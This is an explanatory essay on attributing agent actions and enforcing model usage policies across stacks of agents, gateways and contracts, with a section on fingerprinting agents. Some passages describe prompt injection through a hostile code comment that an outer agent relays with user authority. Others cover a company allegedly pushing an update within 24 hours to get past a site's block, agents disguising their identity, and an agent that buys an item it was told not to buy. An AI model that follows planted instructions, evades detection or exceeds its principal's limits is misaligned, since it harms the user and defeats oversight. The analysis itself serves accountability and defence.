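# Attributing actions and enforcing usage policy when one AI agent drives another

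## How one agent comes to drive another, and what each party can see

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or placing orders. People operate agents, and increasingly other agents do too. Attribution means working out which software, account and person an action came from. Companies that sell access to models need attribution to enforce their usage policies, which set out who may use a model, for what purposes and through which software. Attribution becomes difficult when one company's agent operates another's, because each company handles and records only its own part of the job.

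### The parts of an agent and the path of a request

A model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The program around it, the harness, sends it prompts, gives it tools and carries out the actions it requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" this way in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* counts both Claude Code and Codex, the coding agent from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, as harnesses for software work. The model and harness together make up the agent. The provider is the company that runs a model or an agent and sets the rules for its use.

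The uses OpenAI may prohibit include threats, weapons development, illicit activity and attempts to get around its safeguards. It looks for violations with automated systems that analyse content and behaviour, and it can revoke a customer's access. These systems can analyse only what reaches the company, so detection depends heavily on what a request contains.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex communicates with OpenAI's servers. The harness assembles a request from instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and sends it with a credential that identifies an account. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a command, the harness runs it on the user's machine, appends the output to the conversation and sends a new request. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends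 the full history each time instead of relying on the server to store it, partly so that customers who have opted out of data retention can use Codex.

The provider therefore receives a lot of text but has much less assurance about where it came from. Every item in a request has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which sets how much weight the model should give it. In Codex, the server controls only the content of the system message, while the client sets the instructions and the tools. Codex also gives the "user" role to text that no user typed, such as a description of the current folder. Because the role marks only priority, a request supplied by another program gets the same "user" role as one typed by a person.

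The provider's knowledge of actions is similarly limited. The provider sees the model's request to run a command and the output the harness sent back, but does not observe the command running.

### Ways to drive an agent

The outer agent drives the inner agent. The stack is everything between the person who wants something done and the action that results.

The simplest way for one agent to drive another is through a paid programming interface, or API. The outer agent's maker buys access, and the outer agent's program sends requests and reads the answers. If the API serves only a model, the customer supplies the entire harness. If it serves a finished agent, the provider runs the inner agent's loop and the customer sends tasks. Either way, the provider sees the customer's account and its requests. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable identifier for each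 of their end users.

An outer agent can also run another company's command-line agent as a program on the same machine, which OpenAI openly supports for Codex. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) lists a command mode that runs a task to completion without a person present, a software library, and the App Server, a long-running process through which other programs control Codex. The makers of the JetBrains and Xcode programming environments use the App Server to put Codex inside their products. Before any work starts, the client, meaning the program that connects to the App Server, must send an opening message with its name and version. The client's developer chooses the name. For example, OpenAI's VS Code extension sends "codex_vscode".

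When Codex needs permission to run a command, the App Server waits for the client to answer "allow" or "deny". In an editor, a person answers by clicking a button. If the client is an agent, its harness can return the answer, so an approval in Codex's record doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read the request.

Some products already let one agent drive another. OpenAI publishes a plugin that runs Codex from inside Claude Code, a competitor's agent. According to the announcement, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, the plugin uses the user's existing Codex installation, login and settings. *Codex App-Server Runtime*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes an optional mode in which the company's agent, Hermes, hands whole turns to Codex on the user's ChatGPT subscription. Hermes still handles jobs such as memory and the session database.

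Other agents click and type in a browser or app designed for people. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that an agent working inside the user's own browser may present a service with the same cookies, account identity and device signals as the user would. Some agents that run in cloud browsers sign their traffic. When an agent does not, behavioural detection may sometimes suggest automation, but it cannot reliably establish that the customer authorised the software to act.

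Agent protocols are a more orderly way for one agent to drive another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a harness to call outside tools, and a whole agent can sit behind it as though it were one tool. Codex had such a mode, with one tool to start a session and another to continue it. The calling program could not see what happened inside the session, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *From codex mcp-server to App Server and Codex Plugin*. OpenAI deprecated the mode on 24 August 2026 in favour of the App Server, which offers 88 methods by Vaughan's count and gives the caller a fuller view of the inner agent. The inner agent's view of the caller still depends on the name that the client supplies.

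Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that different companies may have built. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let them cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". This suits companies that would rather not expose how their agents work, but it also leaves each company with an incomplete record of the joint task.

Finally, requests can pass through a gateway, a server that receives them from agents and forwards them to a model provider under its own credential. Many organisations run one for their staff. A reseller buys access to a model and passes other people's requests through its own accounts, sometimes a large network of them.

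The gateway determines how much identifying information reaches the provider. Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* lists three identifiers that Claude Code attaches to its requests: one for the session, one for the agent within the session that made the request, and one for the agent that started that agent. The agent identifiers cover only helpers that Claude Code starts inside its own process, so another company's assistant that launched Claude Code from outside would not appear. In its guidance for gateway operators, Anthropic adds that an agent identifier does not name a person or a device, and that gateways may use these identifiers themselves without forwarding them. Claude Code also puts a short block at the start of its prompt with its version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. The provider can use this block for attribution if it arrives.

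OpenRouter is a commercial gateway that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, or scrambled code, derived from its customer's identifier for the end user, and never forwards the original. If the customer supplies no identifier, all its requests share a single account-level identity at the provider, so one end user's violation can lead to a block that affects everyone on the account.

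### A web shop with six parties

The example used throughout is a small web shop whose checkout page has stopped working. The owner asks an assistant from company A to repair it. The assistant starts company B's coding agent under a licence that A holds. A has configured the coding agent to use company C's model through a gateway. A has an account with the gateway, which has its own account with C. The coding agent finds the fault and uses the owner's login to change files at a hosting service.

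| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | The conversation with the assistant, the repaired page, the bills | The coding agent's intermediate steps; which model did the work |
| Company A (assistant) | The owner's request, the assistant's orders to the coding agent, the reported result | Steps that the coding agent does not report; what the gateway does with requests after they arrive |
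| Company B (coding agent) | A's licence, the client name that A's software supplies, any usage data that the program sends home | The owner's conversation with the assistant; whether a person or a program wrote the order |
| Gateway | A's credential, the requests and answers that pass through, their cost | The owner's identity, unless A supplies it; what happened to the files |
| Company C (model) | The gateway's account, the text of every request, any identifiers that the gateway forwards | The owner and company A, unless the text or an identifier reveals them; whether reported tool results are true |
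| Hosting service | The owner's account, a valid login, the changed files | The prompts, the models, and the request that led to the change |

Company C may hold more of the working text (code, commands, error messages and the model's replies) than anyone except the gateway, but the gateway is the only customer it knows. The hosting service knows whose shop it is but not why the files changed. Company B may know less than either, because its program can run on a machine that B does not control and send its model traffic elsewhere.

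Visibility is limited down the stack as well as up. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code uses Anthropic's request format with a gateway, it cannot tell which upstream service the gateway forwards to. In the example, B's coding agent could have the same limitation with respect to company C.

### Software, authority and instructions

The question "who did this?" about an agent's action combines at least three separate questions, though people often treat it as one. Evidence that settles one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

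For company C, the software that sent the request is B's coding agent, by way of the gateway. This attribution is useful because C may allow some harnesses and forbid others, but it leaves out A's assistant.

The software uses the gateway's account at company C and the owner's account at the hosting service. An account can also permit more than its owner has authorized. The shop owner's login, for example, allows any change to the shop, including deleting it, but the owner asked only for a repair. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

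The coding agent follows instructions from several sources. A's assistant writes the order, paraphrasing what the owner wanted, and B's harness adds standing instructions. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that outsiders can steer an agent by placing text in the documents it reads. A hostile comment in the shop's code could thus cause a change that neither the owner nor any of the companies requested, even though the login is valid and the software is genuine.

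Here, a principal is a person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Cheong and colleagues examine the legal concept of a principal and find that it fits AI agents badly. United States agency law presumes that one party delegates and another acts, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the harness, the suppliers of tools, and the user, who has no contract with most of the others. In their view, it is indeterminate who counts as the principal. For the web shop, the commonsense answer is surely the owner, but company C cannot identify the owner as the principal because it has no record of them.

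*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a short example. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so an auditor can identify the immediate executor but cannot recover the chain of responsibility. The paper also proves that if checking a rule requires information that none of the relevant log entries contains, the log can show neither compliance nor violation, however many events it holds. Nian and colleagues say this result is not deep, but it explains why logging more events often doesn't help.

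### The shirt that nobody was supposed to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a hypothetical purchase that is a minimal example of the gap. A person tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the person disputes the charge, the retailer's record shows an order through the customer's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the person set.

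The purchase goes through because the retailer accepts the application's access token. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to accounts, the user approves an application once, and the application then presents this token, a piece of data, as evidence of permission. The user may have given that approval weeks earlier, but the token still permits checkout. The restriction against buying exists only in the agent provider's system, so the retailer finds the token valid and ships the shirt.

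Luitel grants that investigators could find the transaction by matching the user, the provider and the particular agent across the three records. But the retailer may recognise the provider without identifying the agent, and the payment service may label the customer differently. Even a perfect match would not show that the agent bought the shirt on the original instruction. The person might have changed their mind and given a new instruction, or bought the shirt by hand from the same account. To exclude those possibilities, the records need a common reference to the task and to the limits the person approved for it. Some engineers now propose delegation tokens to provide that reference.

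The web shop case has the same weakness but involves more parties. Suppose the owner said to repair the checkout and leave the prices alone, but the prices changed. The hosting service can show a valid login, and Company A can show the owner's instructions. Company C may be able to show the tool call that changed the price file, but it is recorded under the gateway's account among requests from many other customers.

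### Why providers ask, and why honest users wrap

Misuse is the most obvious reason for a provider to want to know who is acting through an account. If the provider can see only the account, it must either tolerate a violation or act against everyone who shares the account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents end-user identifiers as a way to trace abuse to one individual and reduce the chance of disrupting the rest of an organisation. It asks developers to hash usernames or email addresses so that OpenAI does not receive identifying information.

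Similar requests can have quite different prices, depending on whose credential they carry. Providers sell the same models by subscription, with usage limits, and by the token, the small unit of text in which they measure use. When a developer connects Claude Code through a gateway credential, Anthropic bills the owner of the credential that the gateway forwards by the token, and the developer's subscription limits do not apply. If the developer points Claude Code at a gateway without such a credential, a saved subscription login stays in force.

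Cheong and colleagues note that many actors shape an agent's behaviour and few leave traceable evidence of their contribution, which makes it hard to prove who caused a harm. A provider that can show what its own layer received and returned is better placed in a dispute over liability. Providers also worry about distillation, in which a competitor collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model on them. The requests that gather these answers may look like ordinary work.

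Wrapping is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic lists several reasons an organisation might put a gateway in front of a coding agent: the provider's key stays on a server instead of on developers' laptops, one system enforces budgets and keeps audit logs, and the organisation can change providers without touching every machine. When an employee leaves, the organisation can revoke that person's gateway credential without replacing the shared key. Programmers who run Codex from Claude Code may want a second agent to review the first one's work. The shop owner in the example just asked for a repair and has probably never heard of companies B and C.

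Providers allow much of this, with limits. Anthropic permits any gateway that supports one of its accepted request formats, but it does not audit third-party gateways or support using Claude Code with other companies' models. OpenAI built the plugin that lets a competitor's agent drive its own. A provider that detects an outer agent therefore still has to find out whether the use breaks a rule.

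## Writing rules that bind every layer

A usage policy normally binds people through a contract, which binds only those who have agreed to it. In a stack, most of the parties have never dealt with the model's provider. The provider has to bind them indirectly, by placing duties on its own customer and requiring that customer to pass some of them on.

### From provider to customer to end user

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract with the individual user and include the usage policy, so a person who misuses Claude on a personal plan breaks their own agreement. Organisations and developers come under separate commercial terms, and the person using Claude may not have agreed to any terms themselves. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers on its Team and Enterprise plans to inform their users that the usage policy applies. An employee who receives that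 notice has not necessarily promised Anthropic to follow the policy, so if they break it, Anthropic's clearest contractual claim is against the employer.

The policy itself is written to cover more people. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, summarises the September 2025 version in *Anthropic Usage Policy* as covering everyone who submits inputs, including people who come through authorised resellers. In *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the site gives a later version an effective date of 12 November 2026 and includes the end users of third-party integrations. But stating that a policy covers someone does not make that person a party to a contract, and an end user three layers away may never have seen the policy. The provider can still hold its direct customer responsible for whatever arrives through the account.

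That gives the customer a reason to write similar rules into its own terms, but it may omit a rule or be unable to check whether its users comply. An early version of Anthropic's customer terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. But a customer can only provide information it has recorded, and a company that resells access may know little about the people who end up using it.

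### Competing models, resale and automated use

Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models, and from reselling it without express approval. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the same clause from the general commercial terms, with a ban on supporting anyone else's attempt to do these things. Under that ban, a company in a stack that forwards requests for a competitor's distillation effort could breach its own contract without training a model itself. The clause doesn't expressly require that the company know what the third party is doing, and an intermediary often won't know.

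OpenAI's and Google's terms overlap with Anthropic's but differ somewhat in what they prohibit. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's business terms prohibited using outputs to develop competing models, and also prohibited buying, selling or transferring API keys. Google's Gemini API terms also prohibited using the service to develop competing models. Anthropic's wording is broader because it covers competing products as well as models. Read literally, it could prohibit a coding agent that runs on Claude and competes with Claude Code, although Anthropic sells API access to companies that make such agents.

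Whether one program may send prompts to another can depend on the route it uses and whose credential it presents. OpenAI's consumer terms of 2025 prohibited automatically extracting data or outputs from its services, which seems to cover an outer agent that reads ChatGPT's replies off a web page. Yet OpenAI supports programs that run Codex with no person present. Anthropic makes a similar distinction by type of credential. According to its *Legal and compliance*, the subscription login is for ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other applications, and the advertised limits on Pro and Max plans assume "ordinary, individual usage". Developers who build products should use API keys. They may not offer the Claude login inside their own applications or route their users' requests through subscription credentials.

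### What Anthropic's conditions for Claude Code make attributable

A company that wants to install or run Claude Code inside its own product must accept further conditions, unless it has a different agreement with Anthropic.

It must run the program as Anthropic published it, with every built-in sign-in method left intact. This helps identify the software, because an unmodified copy attaches the version details and session identifiers Anthropic intended. A request that lacks them, or carries unusual ones, deserves a closer look. The condition does not account for the outer agent, because a program can start an unmodified copy and write all of its instructions.

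Each end user must also sign in with their own Anthropic API key, Claude subscription or account with a cloud company that hosts Claude. This ties usage to a customer, so Anthropic can act against one user's account alone. If the user signs in through a cloud company, that company holds the account, so Anthropic may need its help to find the customer.

The product's maker also may not pay for, resell or "intermediate" Claude usage on its users' behalf. Each user pays under their own agreement with Anthropic or with the cloud company. This rules out pooled accounts, in which one customer holds the contract for thousands of strangers, and gives each user a direct contract they would otherwise lack.

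These conditions apply to products that contain Claude Code. A developer who writes their own harness and calls the Claude API can generally serve all their users through their own key, and Anthropic then sees one account for the whole product. Organisations may also give keys to their own authorised users, as long as the key's owner pays for the usage and does not resell it. Usage can then be traced to the organisation, but tracing it to an individual depends on the organisation's internal records.

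Even when everyone complies, the conditions identify the inner program and the paying customer but not who wrote a particular instruction. The user may have typed it, or another company's agent may have written it while the user was asleep. The conditions also depend on each party keeping its promises. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce the credential rules without notice, as it has done against some third-party harnesses, but it can only act on breaches it detects.

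### Ranking instructions from another agent

Contracts govern companies and people, but the inner agent's model has to decide how to handle each message as it arrives, often without access to a contract. Providers therefore also write rules for the model and train it to follow them.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, rank OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Text returned by a tool or quoted in a message has no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. A user or developer can give such text authority, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in a certain file.

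Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, has a comparable order. The January 2026 version names Anthropic, operators (the companies that build on Claude) and users as the parties whose instructions count. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, and an AI agent can fill either role. An outer agent that writes in the user's place therefore gets roughly the trust a user would. Claude should treat instructions from a document, or from an agent with no such role, as information. Authority is not supposed to grow as it passes down a chain of agents. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against whatever other evidence it has.

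These rules sort messages by their position in the prompt, which the sender often controls, as the client largely does in Codex. Suppose a message begins with the claim that a hospital's security team wrote it. If an impostor sends the same text, the model receives the same input, so no model, however capable, could tell the two senders apart. Context can make the claim more or less likely, but it can't verify it. Verification requires another system to check a credential and put the result in a part of the prompt that the sender can't write to, and the model then relies on that system's check.

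In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat its reply as a policy by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that works best across the whole group. Claude should usually help if nearly all of them would use the answer harmlessly and the rest would do only mild harm. For some tasks, the potential harm is so great that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This is sensible, but it means Claude sometimes refuses honest senders because of what others might do.

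Paraphrasing can also give an instruction authority it shouldn't have. A hostile comment in the web shop's code would reach the coding agent as tool output, which has no authority. But if company A's assistant read the comment first and worked it into its order, the same instruction would arrive with a user's authority. The inner model could then obey whoever wrote the comment, even if it followed its ranking of instruction sources perfectly.

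### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website usually has a contract with its customer but not with the maker of the agent that visits it. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on what a website can do about an unwanted agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not interact with the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website, that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and that its complaint alleges Perplexity released an update within 24 hours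 that got past it. Amazon (2025) insisted in a letter of 31 October that shopping agents "must operate transparently", and it sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on its Californian counterpart. The CFAA lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

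The appeals court asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind the court's answer. Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser display to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return, while the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses the store and the assistant is a tool, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access and that word refers to a person or a company. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the judges ruled against a company that caused messages to go out on Facebook, but they mostly assumed that the company had gained access and argued about whether it was authorised. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals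 of ordinary people who use an AI browser.

On this reasoning, the result depended on whose machine sent the requests, so Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent made no difference. A company whose servers contact a website directly might well fare worse. The judges tried to keep the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

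On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, FindLaw). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and it still stands in December 2026. Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August holding covers only the facts then before the judges, so new facts could reopen the question of access.

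Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to the store got a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

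That phrase points to the weakness of the contract route. Amazon's customers agreed to its terms, but Amazon still has to connect the agent's maker to that promise. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA but later won on its user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. But hiQ had its own agreement with LinkedIn, which it breached by scraping and using fake profiles. A company that only supplies software to someone else's customer may have made no such promise.

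Amazon could pursue the customers themselves. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from before the August ruling, suggests that users may be the more appropriate target, since a principal answers for an agent's conduct. It adds that Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed course. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, worries that people may incur serious liability during ordinary browsing if websites can enforce any restriction they write. But he also asks why the law should not back Amazon's wishes, since Amazon stated them about as clearly as a company can.

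### Who answers for harm

When several companies' agents combine, an injured person has to show which of them caused the loss. Cheong and colleagues found that agency law fits such cases poorly, and Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, finds the same of other doctrines. Employers are liable for what employees do with their authority, but when one agent picks another at run time, that choice may not have been authorised by anyone. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Courts can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and companies seldom record what passes between agents.

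Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law does not settle which company is responsible when three companies' systems interact, so each can still blame the other two. The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and has a similar gap when an agent calls another company's tool that the deployer never knew about.

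Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output and the developer who built it. A common identity standard would make it possible to verify the developer. Legislators would then choose how to allocate fault among the developers.

The choice affects who bears the loss. Suppose the web shop's prices change against the owner's instructions, the owner loses $10,000, and a court puts 60% of the fault on company A, 30% on B and 10% on C. Under proportional fault, the owner collects $6,000 from A, $3,000 from B and $1,000 from C, and bears the shortfall if one of them has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full sum from any of the three, which must then seek contributions from the others. A third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating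 agent, here company A, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

The presumption puts the smallest burden on the injured person, who has few records, and gives the coordinating company a strong reason to keep good ones. It works less well if the outer agent is a script that a customer wrote at home. Srinivasan's criticism of the existing rules is also strongest for agents that choose their partners while running. In the web shop, company A chose the coding agent and the model beforehand, so a court could treat A much like any firm that assembles a product from other firms' parts.

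### The missing contracts in the web shop

The web shop involves six parties and fifteen possible pairs. Only five of those pairs have a contract that covers this job.

| Parties | Contract | Rules it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner and company A | A's terms of service | What the owner may ask for; A's duties to the owner |
| Company A and company B | Licence for the coding agent | B's rules on who may run its program, and for whom |
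| Company A and the gateway | Gateway account | The gateway's rules, and any that C requires it to pass on |
| Gateway and company C | C's commercial terms | C's usage policy; limits on resale |
| Shop owner and the hosting service | Hosting terms | The host's rules on automated access and shared logins |
| Owner and B, the gateway or C | None | |
| Company A and company C | None | |
| Company B and the gateway or C | None | |
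| Hosting service and A, B, the gateway or C | None | |

Company C's policy reaches the owner only through the gateway and then company A. If the gateway's terms omit a rule and A breaks it, C has no contractual claim against A and can act only against the gateway. Company B has no chain of contracts connecting it to C, even though its harness writes many of the instructions that C's model receives.

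If company B applied Anthropic's conditions for Claude Code, A's arrangement would probably break them. A runs the coding agent for the owner under A's own licence and pays for the model, whereas the conditions require the owner to use their own credential and pay the bill. Compliance would give the owner a direct agreement with the model's provider or a cloud company and close one of the largest gaps in the table. But the owner would have to open and pay for an account with a company they don't know to get a checkout page repaired.

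Like Amazon, the hosting service can hold the owner to its terms but has no agreement with the companies whose software changed the files. Whether hacking law would help depends on where the coding agent runs, which the owner is unlikely to know. If it runs on the owner's computer, the August ruling suggests that the owner is the one who accessed the host. If it runs on company A's servers and contacts the host from there, the ruling leaves the question open.

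## Recognising the calling software by fingerprinting

A rule about which software may call a service works only if someone can recognise the software. When a program doesn't identify itself, or its declaration looks doubtful, a provider or website can fingerprint it by comparing the session's traits with those of programs it has recorded before. The result is a best guess, which is less reliable the more easily another program could have the same traits.

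### Traits and the cost of imitating them

The simplest trait is the name a program supplies, such as a browser's user-agent string or the client name sent to Codex's App Server. A developer can change this name by editing a line of text, so it is very easy to imitate, but many defences still rely on it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents against the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself.

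A false name can also conflict with other evidence. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that the "stealth" modes some agents offer often made them easier to detect, because the disguises created contradictions that are rare in real browsers. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, set up decoy servers for attacking agents and correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. When they told agents to hide their model, the declared names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

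A connection's IP address shows roughly where the connection comes from and whether it belongs to a data centre. Before an encrypted connection starts, the client sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. The list varies with the program's networking code, and a website can reduce it to a short identifier and look it up. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) judge this the hardest layer to imitate because it requires customising the browser's networking code, but they did not test that judgement.

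However, many agents do not need to imitate anything, because they work in the user's own browser and share its network traits and IP address. Some traits also depend more on the computer than on the program. Kang and colleagues' six agents fell into two groups by their order of encryption methods, probably because of the machines that hosted them, so the same agent might look different on another host.

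A relay also hides the network traits of the software behind it. In the web shop, company C sees the gateway's connection, no matter which harness wrote the request. An eavesdropper nearer the user would see more. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how someone intercepting traffic between a user and an agent could train a classifier to recognise the agent from its traffic patterns.

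A model's provider can read the prompt, which a website cannot. Developers word their standing instructions and tool definitions differently, so the wording can help identify the calling software. Copying another program's wording takes more work than changing a name, because the tools described have to match what the program can do, but it is possible because the client controls all of the text. Researchers have mostly tested fingerprinting by websites, so there is little public evidence on how accurate prompt matching is.

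The closest evidence comes from pull requests, which programmers use to propose changes to a shared project. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that coding agents can be told apart mainly by how they describe their changes, and that analysing the code itself helped very little. Removing the lines in which agents name themselves lowered its classifier's score by only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The prompt identifies the harness nearest to the model, which may not be the one directing the work. Nous Research's guide *Claude Code* describes how the company's Hermes agent delegates programming jobs to Claude Code through the terminal. Anthropic then receives Claude Code's standing instructions and tools, and only the wording and timing of the orders can reveal that Hermes sent them.

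Behaviour is harder to imitate in full. Wang and colleagues recorded large differences in how seven browsing agents fill in a form. Some paste the text, some insert it without any keystrokes, and others press keys a few thousandths of a second apart. None of them moved the pointer continuously between clicks, as people do. Timing is the weakest part of this evidence, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) treats the timing of requests as unreliable because it is easy to alter. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) used clicks, scrolls and pauses to identify the model behind a browsing agent, and timing was the strongest signal. Disturbing the timing made a classifier trained on undisturbed sessions much less accurate, but retraining largely restored its accuracy.

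A behavioural trait may also belong to a component that many agents share. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, traced their signal to Playwright, a common browser automation tool, and found no sign that it came from the model's reasoning. Because ordinary test scripts use Playwright too, the trait is good evidence of automation but does little to identify the software behind it.

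### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar software

Most studies report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if a classifier finds most of a program's sessions and is usually right when it attributes a session to that program. For software that was not in the training data, some studies report AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random session from such software as more unusual than a random session from software it was trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

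| Study | Sample | Result in familiar conditions | Result in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 1,383 visits by agents, older automation tools and people | 99% correct with all signals | No test on unseen agents |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 runs each; 30 people | 100% correct on behaviour | No test on new versions |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 1,000 trials each; 56 people | F1 above 0.99 on behaviour | F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 on a new task |
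| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, 1,050 web tasks | Average F1 of about 0.75 | Near chance with a new harness |
| Ghaleb | 33,580 pull requests by five agents; 6,618 by people | F1 of 0.96, weighted by agent | AUC of 0.84 on unseen agents |

The near-perfect scores depend on combining signals or watching for a while, so a website that wants to stop an agent on arrival has to act on weaker evidence. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier was right 60% of the time with IP information, 45% with the encryption message and 81% with both. It reached 99% only with details of the browser, which a page's scripts collect after it loads. In Kang and colleagues' test, F1 was only a little above 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score.

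The scores also come from testing on the same agents, tasks and machines that supplied the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on a third, F1 stayed above 0.93 if the classifier used browser details as well as behaviour. But those details largely reflected the researchers' own test machines, which were used for both training and testing. A deployed classifier would have to recognise agents running on machines that were not in its training data, and I expect browser details to help less there.

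Changing the harness reduced the classifier's performance even more. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models through two harnesses, and a classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on the other. Training on both brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The harness evidently leaves a strong fingerprint of its own. This is encouraging for a provider that mainly wants to identify the harness, but identifying the model requires samples of each combination of model and harness.

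New software is harder to identify, because a classifier trained on six agents will assign a seventh to one of the six unless it can also output "unknown". Lugoloobi and colleagues tested that option by leaving one model at a time out of training. Most models had an AUC above 0.60, but Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to recognise when included in training, fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. Updating a classifier can take few labelled examples, though. Ghaleb's system can add a new agent from ten pull requests.

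An average score can hide poor results on software that appears rarely in the data. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.97 on the same five agents that Ghaleb studied. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and Claude Code 1.4%, so a classifier can do badly on Claude Code and still have a high average. Ghaleb's F1 falls from 0.96 to 0.84 when all five agents count equally.

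Honest customers need a detector that rarely mistakes a person for an agent, but the studies include too few people to establish how often this happens. *Proof-of-Agentness* tested four classifiers on 600 visits, and all four recognised every human visit, but only 24 of the visits were human. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human visits would still make no errors on 24 of them about 8% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent human visits with no mistakes.

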